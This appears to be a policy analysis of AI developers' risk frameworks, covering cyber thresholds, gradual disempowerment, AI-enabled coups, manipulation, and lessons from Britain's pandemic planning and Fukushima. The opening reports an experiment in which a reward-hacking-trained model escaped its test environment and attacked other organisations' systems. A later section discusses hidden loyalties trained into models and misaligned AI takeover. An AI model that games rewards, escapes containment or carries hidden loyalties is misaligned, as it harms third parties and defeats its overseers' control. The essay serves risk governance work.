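An experiment at Anthropic suggests that hacking skill is only part of the danger. Researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, it then tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. A threshold for cyber capability would not detect this difference, because it measures whether a model can break into a computer, not how readily it does so without permission.

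Reporting rules can also miss such incidents. Under Anthropic's legislative proposal, a developer would have to report a loss of control only if it killed or injured someone. The developer would also have to report a model that deceived it to get around controls, but only if this happened outside tests designed to provoke such deception and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into someone else's computers and hurt nobody might therefore go unreported. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their incidents, but another company might prefer not to.

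### What listing changed

The companies differed most clearly in the commitments they had made beforehand. OpenAI had published its current framework in April 2025, sixteen months before Astra appeared to reach the Critical level, so outsiders knew what would trigger a slowdown and could have pointed to a broken promise if OpenAI had ignored the result. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, or ended the restrictions a week later, without breaking any promise about cyber capability.

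However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The framework required OpenAI to stop and strengthen its safeguards, but the company had to develop much of the response in August, and it then judged for itself that the result was good enough. Listing a threat also did not lead to the longer delay, since 63 days passed between the Mythos Preview announcement and the release of Fable 5, compared with 27 days for Astra. The comparison is rough because Fable 5 was a new release, but it shows that a company can be cautious about a threat that is not on its list.

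Public reporting differed less. Both companies published detailed cyber results, and Anthropic's system card had a section on cybersecurity skills even though its scaling policy set no threshold for them. OpenAI's readers also learned what the results meant for the release, because a "Critical" rating has consequences, unlike a score of 84% on a browser test. Companies can also fail to meet formal reporting duties. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview before publishing the analysis its own policy required. That duty applies to any significantly more capable model, whichever threats the policy lists.

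OpenAI announced its concern about Astra impressively fast, within a day of reaching it. But the threshold did not prevent the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's monitoring had gaps even though Sol was rated High, and the more dangerous rating came after the breach and applied to Astra, which had not caused it. The timing also makes OpenAI's slowdown hard to interpret, since the company attributed its two-week pause in training to the breach and tightened its controls again after the Astra finding.

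Anthropic also paused training in its higher-risk environments for several weeks, even though no cyber threshold required it. The pause weakens the contrast in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* between OpenAI's slowdown and Anthropic's decision not to slow development broadly, although OpenAI did hold back its largest training run until 28 August. Axios also reports that Anthropic raised its rating for high-stakes misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of the cyber incidents. Cyber risk therefore affected the risk report through the existing misalignment category, despite not being a listed threat itself.

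The difference may matter most for unreleased models. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even for internal use once a model reaches the Critical level. Anthropic's staff heavily use an unreleased model, called Model 2 in its August report, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic monitors much of this use and has tightened its security, but it has not published a level of hacking ability at which it must do more.

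OpenAI was still testing for Critical cyber capability when it published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety case before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This rule would apply before anyone knew whether the model had crossed a cyber threshold, and would cover the training and testing environments that the earlier safeguards had left exposed.

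## Gradual and political harms that single-incident scenarios leave out

Some of the largest harms that AI might cause, such as people slowly losing their economic and political influence to AI systems, would have no identifiable culprit, date or step at which a safeguard should have stopped them. A threat scenario needs most of those details. Safeguards also act on one company's model, usually by refusing a request, blocking a user or delaying a release. A gradual harm might come from millions of ordinary requests, to many companies' models, that a filter would have no reason to block.

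Chin describes gradual loss of control as an unintended result of many agents acting at once, and concludes that much of the work of managing it falls "downstream", to whoever oversees AI's integration into society. Most AI safety work examines a single system, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out, but systems that adapt to one another can create dangerous feedback loops. Two models could therefore pass every pre-release test separately and still do damage together. California's SB 53 does not address such gradual harms, because it counts only harm from a single incident.

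### Small disruptions that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline humanity could not recover from. On the "decisive" route, one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, causes the catastrophe. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived.

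The accumulative route starts with local disturbances, such as a wave of fake videos or a trading error. These spread through the links between the economy, politics and the military, and amplify one another. Eventually society passes a critical threshold, beyond which even a modest shock brings sudden change. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

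Several developers already prepare for cyberattacks on power grids, so their scenarios cover the last step of this story. But a developer that assesses the attack by itself will probably estimate the damage to a society that is otherwise working reasonably well. The same attack would do far more harm in the weakened society Kasirzadeh describes in 2040. Even if a safeguard stopped the attack, a bank failure or a drought might trigger the collapse instead.

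Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. COVID-19 shows that disruption spreads quickly, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. Her argument is more convincing for a severe catastrophe than for an existential one, and she allows for that weaker version.

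She also answers the objection that such a process is too complex to predict. She proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. This seems sensible, but she doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, so the monitors would not know how close they were to one. A developer could reduce some of the disturbances, for instance by blocking fraud and fake videos, and could give these bodies its records of misuse, though it could not work out the total disturbance from those records alone.

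### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Reducing one danger may not reduce the overall risk. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, express this in a formula:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes it more likely to succumb to a hazard, and exposure is how much contact society has with that hazard. The water utility is vulnerable if its staff have forgotten how to run the plant by hand, and a country's exposure grows with the number of plants that use the same assistant. Suppose a new version makes half as many dangerous errors at each plant. Utilities then stop training operators, which doubles the harm from each error, and three times as many plants install the assistant. The country's total risk triples (0.5 × 2 × 3), even though the model is safer.

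Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some are "ontological", which means they come from human nature or our location in space and time. Others are passive (nobody acted), active (somebody acted badly) or intentional (somebody created the weakness on purpose). The origin affects the remedy. If nobody thought to train the operators, a reminder from the regulator might be enough, but if the utility cut the training to save money, the regulator would probably have to require it.

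A safeguard against one scenario can make others worse. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance that catches people trying to engineer a pandemic. A totalitarian government could use the same technology for repression. The surveillance might also reveal where nuclear weapons are hidden, which would weaken deterrence. They also warn that a simple technical fix can give politicians an excuse to avoid harder changes.

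The formula is hard to use for setting priorities because its three terms have no agreed units and almost any social problem could count as a vulnerability. Liu and colleagues argue more convincingly for considering all three terms than for calculating the result. Exposure is probably the second easiest term for a developer to change, after the hazard itself. The supplier could refuse to sell the assistant to plants that have no manual fallback, or avoid updating every plant on the same day.

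### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control even if every AI system did what its user asked. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and workers' pay is about 60%, so businesses depend on people as both customers and staff.

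AI could remove that dependence in stages:

1. Companies that let AI systems make decisions outcompete those that insist on close human oversight. People also stop training for work that they expect AI to take over, which makes the switch more necessary.
2. Wages fall as a share of the economy, and so does people's power as consumers.
3. Governments raise more of their taxes from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens. "Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, already show this tendency.
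4. Automated police and armies replace people who could have refused an order.
5. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people.

People might remain comfortable while they lose influence, with rising GDP hiding the loss. In a worse version, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. Obvious remedies can also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

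Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the chance of extinction through a gradual handover at 50%. That is a personal guess, but even a much lower chance would justify prioritising this threat alongside the ones that developers already prioritise.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes matters worse. In both accounts, society moves towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist, and expects countries to take different paths. A trend could therefore stall or reverse.

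Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that those who resist the pressure to automate will eventually lose out to those who don't. This seems truer late in the process than early, because a strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers. Jedlička's objection makes complete disempowerment seem less likely, but much depends on whether the backlash comes while people still have leverage. The backlash could also do harm itself. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a major social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". No developer's list of threats describes such an upheaval.

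A developer's safeguards could do little here. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how strongly models influence people's emotions and beliefs, and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. A developer could measure its models' influence in its own laboratory and contribute data on corporate decisions. They also suggest measures such as taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies and countries will try harder to get around a rule when the use it forbids is more valuable.

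### Coups that need few people

Particular people carry out a coup, usually on a particular date, but they may be people who are trusted under ordinary safeguards, such as a president, a general or the head of an AI company. In the past, anyone who seized power needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the danger that AI systems could replace those soldiers and officials.

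A person or small group could use AI to seize power in several ways. A leader might replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. An insider at an AI company might train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later buys. For example, a chief executive could order engineers to add the loyalty, sell the model to the government for running drones and offices, and wait for a political crisis in which to use it. A small group might also keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons faster than anyone could respond.

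Arguably, such a plan works only if the armed forces have already given AI systems real control over weapons and no rival has a comparable model it could use to expose the plan. Both conditions are hard to meet today. But armed forces may give up control gradually because automation is cheaper and faster, and a company that automates its own research might pull far ahead of its rivals.

A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that a human coup would make it easier for misaligned AI systems to take over. The plotters would have to trust the systems to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep the systems in check. Safeguards against human coups may therefore help prevent AI takeover, and vice versa.

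Developers can do much more about coups than about gradual disempowerment. They can train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, let outsiders examine models for hidden loyalties, and prevent any small group from having sole access to the best models. Checking customers' identities would not stop a plotter who runs the company.

Anthropic's scaling policy partly covers this danger through its threshold for automated research and development. The threshold applies to AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, where fast progress might threaten international security or rapidly disrupt "the global balance of power". For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers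 at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

At that point, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict what even their most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, can do with the models. This is one of the few published measures aimed at the people in charge of an AI company. But Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone. Its own plan is to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic's general reason for not acting alone is that careful developers might fall behind careless ones. That reason seems weaker here, since a company can limit its chief executive's access without giving up much of its research. The threshold depends on speed, so a slow shift of power from citizens to AI companies would not cross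 it.

### Why untidy risks get less attention

The lawyer Karin Kuhlemann (2019), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, divides catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. *A gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting* summarises the sexy ones as neatly defined and centred on technology, and the unsexy ones as gradual, arising from people's behaviour, and hard to study or explain. An engineered virus would be a sexy risk, and a slow loss of public oversight would be an unsexy one.

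Kuhlemann blames the neglect of unsexy risks on their complexity, their slow pace and our cognitive biases. When a problem grows a little each year, people get used to it and no particular year seems to call for action. In her talk *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, she adds that people play such problems down or don't treat them as catastrophic risks.

Neglect does not prove that a risk is large, though. Kuhlemann's main example is overpopulation, and many people would dispute that choice now that birth rates have fallen in most countries. A developer may also have good reason to concentrate on neatly defined risks, because those are the ones it can build a filter or a test for. Still, her argument is a useful check on criteria such as OpenAI's measurability requirement, which favours neat risks. This bias arises when staff decide what to assess, so no safeguard on a model would correct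 it.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and brought back manipulation

Persuasion was one of the four categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is usually rare because it takes people a lot of effort, whereas a model could produce it at almost no cost. It defined four levels by comparing the model's content with human persuasion:

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is |
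|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower on this scale after safeguards, and could continue developing one only if it rated high or lower. The upper levels were hard to test because, although researchers can ask readers whether a model's article changed their minds as much as a journalist's did, they can't run an experiment on changing a whole country.

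In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that the framework covers only severe harms and that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, continued to investigate influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion), and supported state legislation on content provenance (records of where content came from).

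These measures are useful, but a provenance label shows only that AI made a video, not whether the video is misleading. The change also means that no level of persuasive skill would now block a model's release under the framework. The definition of severe harm fits this threat poorly, because a manipulated election might kill nobody and have no obvious monetary cost, yet bring to power a government that does enormous damage later. In 2023, OpenAI called persuasion at the critical level "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", a danger its 2025 explanation does not address.

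The subject returned in 2026 because the European Commission's code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation. In its governance framework for the European and Californian rules, OpenAI defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory because the area is so new. This is odd, since it had published four levels of persuasion more than two years earlier. Its document also lacks the measurable tiers that the code calls for.

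OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release has some merit. An influence operation might use hundreds of accounts to publish posts that look harmless individually. Tests of single answers would miss this, but usage records could reveal the pattern. Monitoring is less suited to an assistant that gradually changes a lonely user's politics over a year of friendly conversation, because there are no coordinated accounts to find and perhaps nobody intended the result. Monitoring also can only detect manipulation after it has begun.

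Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Outsiders can therefore ask before a release whether a Google DeepMind model has reached that level, while OpenAI has no manipulation threshold to ask about. Google DeepMind still has to find a convincing test for the level. Because the level concerns misuse, it also seems to leave out cases where an assistant changes a lonely user's views without anyone planning it.

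### Who is responsible for structural risks

Google DeepMind is more reluctant to take on harms that arise from society as a whole. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains the company's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment and leaves "structural risks" out of scope. These harms come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have been enough to prevent them.

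Their reason is that each structural risk may need its own solution, often including new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create by itself. They still expect technical work to help governments. For example, if developers learn to train models towards any chosen goal, regulators could require behaviour that is hard to define in exact rules.

A democratic argument also supports this position. A company that limited how many jobs its customers could automate would be making economic policy for millions of people who never voted for it. Many people who worry about the power of AI companies would also object to that.

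Critics reply that developers help create these risks. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door. People choose whether to walk through it, but other people chose to open it, sometimes because those who wanted to walk through had paid them. On this view, developers share responsibility with the governments and businesses that adopt their products. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI companies have a financial incentive to oppose some regulation. A company could stop lobbying against such rules without waiting for any new institution.

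The definition of structural risk also makes it easy for everyone to avoid responsibility. Suppose five companies sell AI systems that replace government officials, and if any one of them stopped, the other four would quickly take over its customers. Each could truthfully say that stopping would have changed nothing, although together they caused the whole problem. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative AI risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which raise the same difficulty, yet few people conclude that large polluters have no responsibility.

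Shah and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that competition could lead to a race to the bottom on safety and calling for broader agreement on standards. Such a race is itself a structural risk, and it also weakens safeguards against misuse. A novice who cannot get help with a biological weapon from one company's model may try another's, but developers do not leave biological weapons out of scope for that reason.

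## Nuclear accidents and pandemics that differed from the planned scenario

Public health officials and nuclear engineers also prepare for a few chosen disasters, and they have had decades longer than AI developers to learn what happens when a different one occurs. In two especially well-documented failures, Britain planned for pandemic influenza but faced Covid-19, and the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan planned for a much smaller tsunami than the one that struck in March 2011.

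### Britain's influenza plan

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, the British government's risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. A 2018 briefing for the health secretary put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. In *Module 1 report*, the first from the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) accepts that influenza was the greatest risk but objects that officials did not assess any other disease as a possible pandemic.

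The assessments described each danger through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning a challenging but plausible version of it. Infectious disease had two:

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Officials modelled the smaller scenario on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that reached many countries but caused only one confirmed infection in Britain. Their expert advisers had called such an outbreak likely, but said they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. The risk assessment included the figure of 200 deaths without mentioning that uncertainty.

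The influenza figures assumed that almost nothing slowed the disease, whereas the 2019 figure for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing (finding the people a patient might have infected) would control the outbreak. The second assumption made the reasoning circular, because it kept the expected deaths low, and the low figure gave nobody a reason to build a tracing system for more than a few hundred cases. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it assumed that a filter worked when deciding whether a threat was serious enough to need one.

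Hallett rejects several witnesses' claim to the Inquiry that nobody could have foreseen Covid-19, because SARS and the deadlier MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that produced the assessments, argued, more practically, that her staff could not have planned for many different pandemics. They were certainly stretched, but one extra scenario might have been enough. A disease that spread as widely as influenza, but that tracing and isolation could slow, would have exposed the missing system.

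### Why testing and tracing stayed small

Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and nobody had updated it. It assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those would die, or about 837,500 people in a population of 67 million. It also assumed that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, so it dealt mainly with coping with the casualties.

Matt Hancock, the UK health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that assuming the spread could not be stopped was a bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He is probably right, although he had an interest in blaming a strategy that he had inherited and had left in place for 18 months. An influenza plan that tried to stop the spread would have produced laboratories and tracers that were useful against Covid-19, while a coronavirus plan would not have produced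 any more tests if it still treated the spread as unstoppable.

Two exercises in 2016 came close to revealing the problem. Exercise Alice, in February, simulated 50 confirmed cases of MERS with about 650 contacts. Participants asked for a plan to increase testing capacity, a paper on how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its own MERS outbreak, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned these tasks to anyone, and the paper on South Korea was among those left unfinished. Exercise Cygnus, in October, had more than 950 participants and simulated an influenza pandemic with up to 400,000 excess deaths. It began in the seventh week of the pandemic, too late for participants to practise containing it. Hallett found that nobody in the department had considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might slow a new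 disease that could cause a pandemic.

When Covid-19 came, the British government abandoned the 2011 strategy, imposed a lockdown it had not planned, and built mass testing and tracing from scratch. South Korea had expanded its laboratory network and isolation beds after MERS, much as participants in Exercise Alice had wanted Britain to do, and it quickly found and isolated its early cases. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the contrast does not show how many lives the preparations saved.

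### The tsunami at Fukushima

A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of events, such as an earthquake or flood of a given size, that engineers must show the plant's safety systems would survive. Fukushima Daiichi's original design assumed a tsunami of about 3 metres, and the operator, TEPCO, later raised the figure to about 6. The tsunami that reached the plant on 11 March 2011 was about 14 metres high, and four of the six reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

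A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so the pumps that cool it need power for days. Fukushima had several sources of power. When the earthquake cut the lines from the grid, the three running reactors shut down automatically and the diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded most of the generators, their switchboards, some of the batteries and the seawater pumps that removed the heat. Much of the electrical equipment was in basements. Each backup could cover for the failure of another, but they all depended on the site staying dry, and all three reactors melted down after it flooded.

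Additional backups may add little protection if one event can disable them all. Suppose each of two generators in a basement fails in 1% of emergencies. If the failures are independent, both fail in one emergency in 10,000. If one emergency in 1,000 also brings a flood that disables both, the chance of losing all power rises to about one in 900. Adding a third generator in the same basement lowers this only to about one in 1,000, because the flood disables that one too. AI safeguards can also share a weakness, as they did on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

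Planners misjudged how long a power outage could last, as well as the height of the tsunami. The Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, a civilian-led group, points to 1990 safety guidelines in which Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission explicitly ruled out the need to consider a prolonged loss of AC power. A plant that could manage for days without power might have survived the tsunami even if its designers had badly underestimated the height.

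Japan's parliament set up the first independent commission in its history, NAIIC, to investigate the Fukushima accident. According to International Business Times UK's *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*, its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, concluded that people "could and should" have foreseen and prevented the accident. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, but the company asked for further study instead of strengthening its defences. Britain had a similar warning in 2003, when the virologist Philip Mortimer wrote that another SARS outbreak might not be controllable and called for more laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds. In both countries, someone had described roughly the right scenario years earlier, but officials planned for a different one.

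### What the wrong plans still achieved

Some of Fukushima's preparations for other events worked. After an earthquake damaged another of its plants, TEPCO built an earthquake-resistant emergency building at Fukushima, which it finished the year before the accident. Staff ran the response from that building. One generator beside reactor 6 also survived the flood and supplied enough power to save reactors 5 and 6. It helped because, unlike the other generators, it was air-cooled and on higher ground.

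Britain's influenza planning helped too. Sir Christopher Wormald, then the most senior official in the health department, told the Inquiry that the country never ran out of protective equipment nationally, though some places ran short or had to use the wrong kind. Officials had also drafted emergency legislation and done some work on how to manage a large number of deaths.

Britain even benefited from preparing for a different emergency, an exit from the European Union without a trade deal. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response, stockpiled critical medicines and learned more about its supply chains. But this work had taken people away from pandemic planning. The board responsible for acting on Exercise Cygnus did not meet for a year from November 2018, and 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020. Much of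 the evidence for these benefits comes from ministers and officials who were defending their own records. Still, it makes sense that staff, medicines and legal powers were useful in an emergency nobody had planned for. Mass testing was not ready in the same way, because neither plan had called for it.

### Planning for functions and capabilities

After Fukushima, nuclear regulators paid more attention to events beyond the design basis. In 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare for losing all AC power and their normal supply of cooling water at the same time. Operators now keep portable pumps and generators in protected places, and depots in Memphis and Phoenix can send more. The order focuses on a function the plant must maintain, cooling the fuel, so nobody has to predict which disaster will interrupt it. A manual fallback at the water utility would similarly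 help maintain service, whatever caused the failure.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States had introduced a similar requirement for plants damaged by large fires or explosions. NAIIC concluded that the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if Japan's regulator had told TEPCO about those measures and TEPCO had adopted them. Preparations for a terrorist attack might therefore have prevented an accident caused by a tsunami.

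Emergency managers use a related approach called all-hazards planning. They write one basic plan for the tasks that most disasters require, such as warning the public, moving people to safety and deciding who is in charge, and add sections for particular hazards. A country does not automatically gain these general abilities by experiencing a disaster. International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) criticises Japan's response to Covid-19, a decade after Fukushima, for lacking both an effective command structure in the prime minister's office and a bureaucracy that could switch quickly to emergency work.

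Capabilities-based planning comes from defence. After the Cold War, American planners sized their forces mainly by imagining wars in Korea and the Persian Gulf. Davis (2002) argued in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning*, written for RAND, that forces designed for a few standard scenarios might do badly if the warning time, the allies or the enemy's strategy turned out differently. He proposed varying such assumptions across a wide range of scenarios, used to test the forces rather than predict the war. Planners would find out where each option succeeds or fails, then choose a mix that does reasonably well in most scenarios within the budget.

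British pandemic policy has moved in the same direction. In its reply to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planners should not rely on one worst case, and said departments must now produce several varied scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which replaced the 2011 document, calls for equipment, skilled people and infrastructure that can adapt to different diseases. It also calls for plans covering five routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, touch, blood or sexual contact, and carriers such as mosquitoes. The government is also creating services for large-scale testing and tracing, according to the UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*.

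The latest national exercise, Pegasus, deliberately used an unfamiliar disease. Over three days in September and October 2025, participants dealt with a new enterovirus from a fictional island, as Parallel Parliament (2025) reports. They practised the emergence and containment phases that Exercise Cygnus had skipped. But ministers declined to create the independent statutory body for emergency preparedness that the Inquiry had recommended, as Markson (2025) notes in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. The government therefore still has the final say on whether it has chosen the right scenarios, although it says it has brought in more outside challenge.

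### When a plan is too general

A plan that covers everything may be too vague to act on. In 2019, the Welsh Government's corporate risk register did not mention pandemic influenza and grouped all civil emergencies under the term "disruption event". Its scores suggested that Wales had become better at dealing with a pandemic. Andrew Goodall, the government's most senior official, later admitted that the entries were too general and had probably given false reassurance.

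General capabilities can create the same problem if nobody specifies how large they must be. In 2019, Britain had contact tracing, isolation beds and laboratories, but Public Health England, which was in charge of tracing, regarded a few hundred cases as "large scale", and the special centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total.

The UK Government therefore still uses a reasonable worst case to decide how much general capability it needs. The current one assumes 840,000 deaths in an unmitigated respiratory pandemic, slightly more than the 2019 version did. A benchmark is necessary, but one scenario cannot set the right size for every capability. For example, an outbreak that nobody tries to contain requires many hospital beds but no contact tracers. It would be safer to size each capability for the plausible scenario that demands the most of it. Hallett also recommends starting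 from existing capabilities and asking how much damage a disease could do.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers can make the same kinds of mistake as the British and Japanese planners. Safeguards designed for a novice may not stop an expert, just as Britain's tracing system could not cope with a large outbreak. The remedies also apply to AI, since some general-purpose safeguards limit what a model can do regardless of who or what misuses it.

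But an attacker, unlike a tsunami, looks for the weakest defence. Suppose a gang could attack a company in two ways, each with a 10% chance of success, and the company cuts one of those chances to 1%. If the gang chose at random, its average chance would fall to 5.5%, but if it learned which way was less protected, its chance would stay at 10%. Publishing a list of priority threats might help it choose. Whether an unlisted attack happens therefore depends less on chance than an accident does, and the better a company protects against the listed scenarios, the more attractive the others become.

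AI capabilities also change much faster than the danger from tsunamis or influenza. Hallett recommends reassessing the national emergency strategy at least every three years, but an AI developer that waited that long would be planning for models that few people still used. But developers can also respond faster, since retraining a classifier takes far less time than building a higher sea wall.

The lack of a long accident record is harder to overcome. British officials could estimate the yearly chance of a pandemic from three in the twentieth century, and Japanese researchers had found sand that a huge tsunami left far inland in 869. AI developers have a few recent incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach, and no catastrophes. Without a longer record, they have little basis for dismissing a scenario as too unlikely. Having one would not guarantee good planning, since SARS and the tsunami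 of 869 were both known before the disasters that resembled them. The Royal Academy of Engineering advised the British government in 2021 to set priorities mainly by impact and preparedness, because likelihood is so hard to judge. That advice seems even more relevant to AI, though impact alone cannot determine priorities, because people can imagine a catastrophic version of almost any threat.

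## Comparing unlike threats and dividing effort among them

A developer that has listed a biological attack, a power cut and a wave of fraud as threats still has to decide how much effort to put into preventing each one. Most methods combine the size of a harm with its likelihood. But AI developers have few past incidents to help them estimate likelihood, and some of the people they want to stop will notice the safeguards and change their plans.

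### Expected damage

Expected damage is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the harms:

expected damage = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + …

The expected annual damage from a harm is its probability in a given year multiplied by the loss if it happens. Suppose a power cut has a 10% chance of happening and would cost £1 billion, while a pandemic has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would cost £10 trillion. The expected damage is £100 million a year for the power cut and £1 billion a year for the pandemic. Anthropic reasons this way when it compares sabotage with other catastrophes.

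Planners should compare how much each safeguard would reduce expected damage, not just these totals. If £5 million of safeguards would halve the risk of the power cut, they would reduce expected damage by £50 million a year. If the same money would reduce the pandemic risk by only 1%, it would reduce expected damage by £10 million a year. In that case, the money would be better spent on the power cut, even though the pandemic is the larger threat.

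Comparing deaths with financial losses also requires an exchange rate. The American state laws imply a rate of $20 million per casualty, because they treat 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of property damage as equivalent minimums. A developer that used a quarter of this figure would rank deadly threats lower, and no measurement could prove that its figure was wrong.

The probabilities are a bigger weakness. If another expert puts the chance of the pandemic at 1 in a million, its expected damage falls to £10 million and the power cut ranks higher. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the cautious option of deliberately overestimating the risk by using the upper end of the plausible range. Unlike OpenAI's measurability requirement, this moves poorly understood threats up the list. It may move them too high, so some of the effort should go into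 narrowing the range.

A probability also depends on how the assessor defines the event. Suppose one conversation in a billion helps somebody do serious harm, and users hold two billion conversations a year. A company could truthfully publish the risk as one in a billion per conversation, or as about an 86% chance of at least one harmful conversation in the year.

Rare extremes also make average damage hard to estimate. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 cyberattacks cost £1 million and the other costs £10 billion. The average is about £11 million, but an analyst who studied 200 attacks would have an 82% chance of seeing no extreme case. The analyst would then estimate the average at £1 million. One remedy is to model the extremes separately and report the probability that damage exceeds a given amount. Murray and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that limits this kind of probability. It requires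 that failures which prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can support such a figure with component tests and decades of flight records.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid precise figures by using a risk matrix, a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other. Assessors place each risk in a cell such as "likely, minor", and the cell's colour shows the risk's priority. Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

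Even a two-by-two grid can produce the error. Suppose assessors count probabilities above 50% and losses above £500 million as high. They colour a risk red if it is high on both measures, amber if high on one, and green if high on neither.

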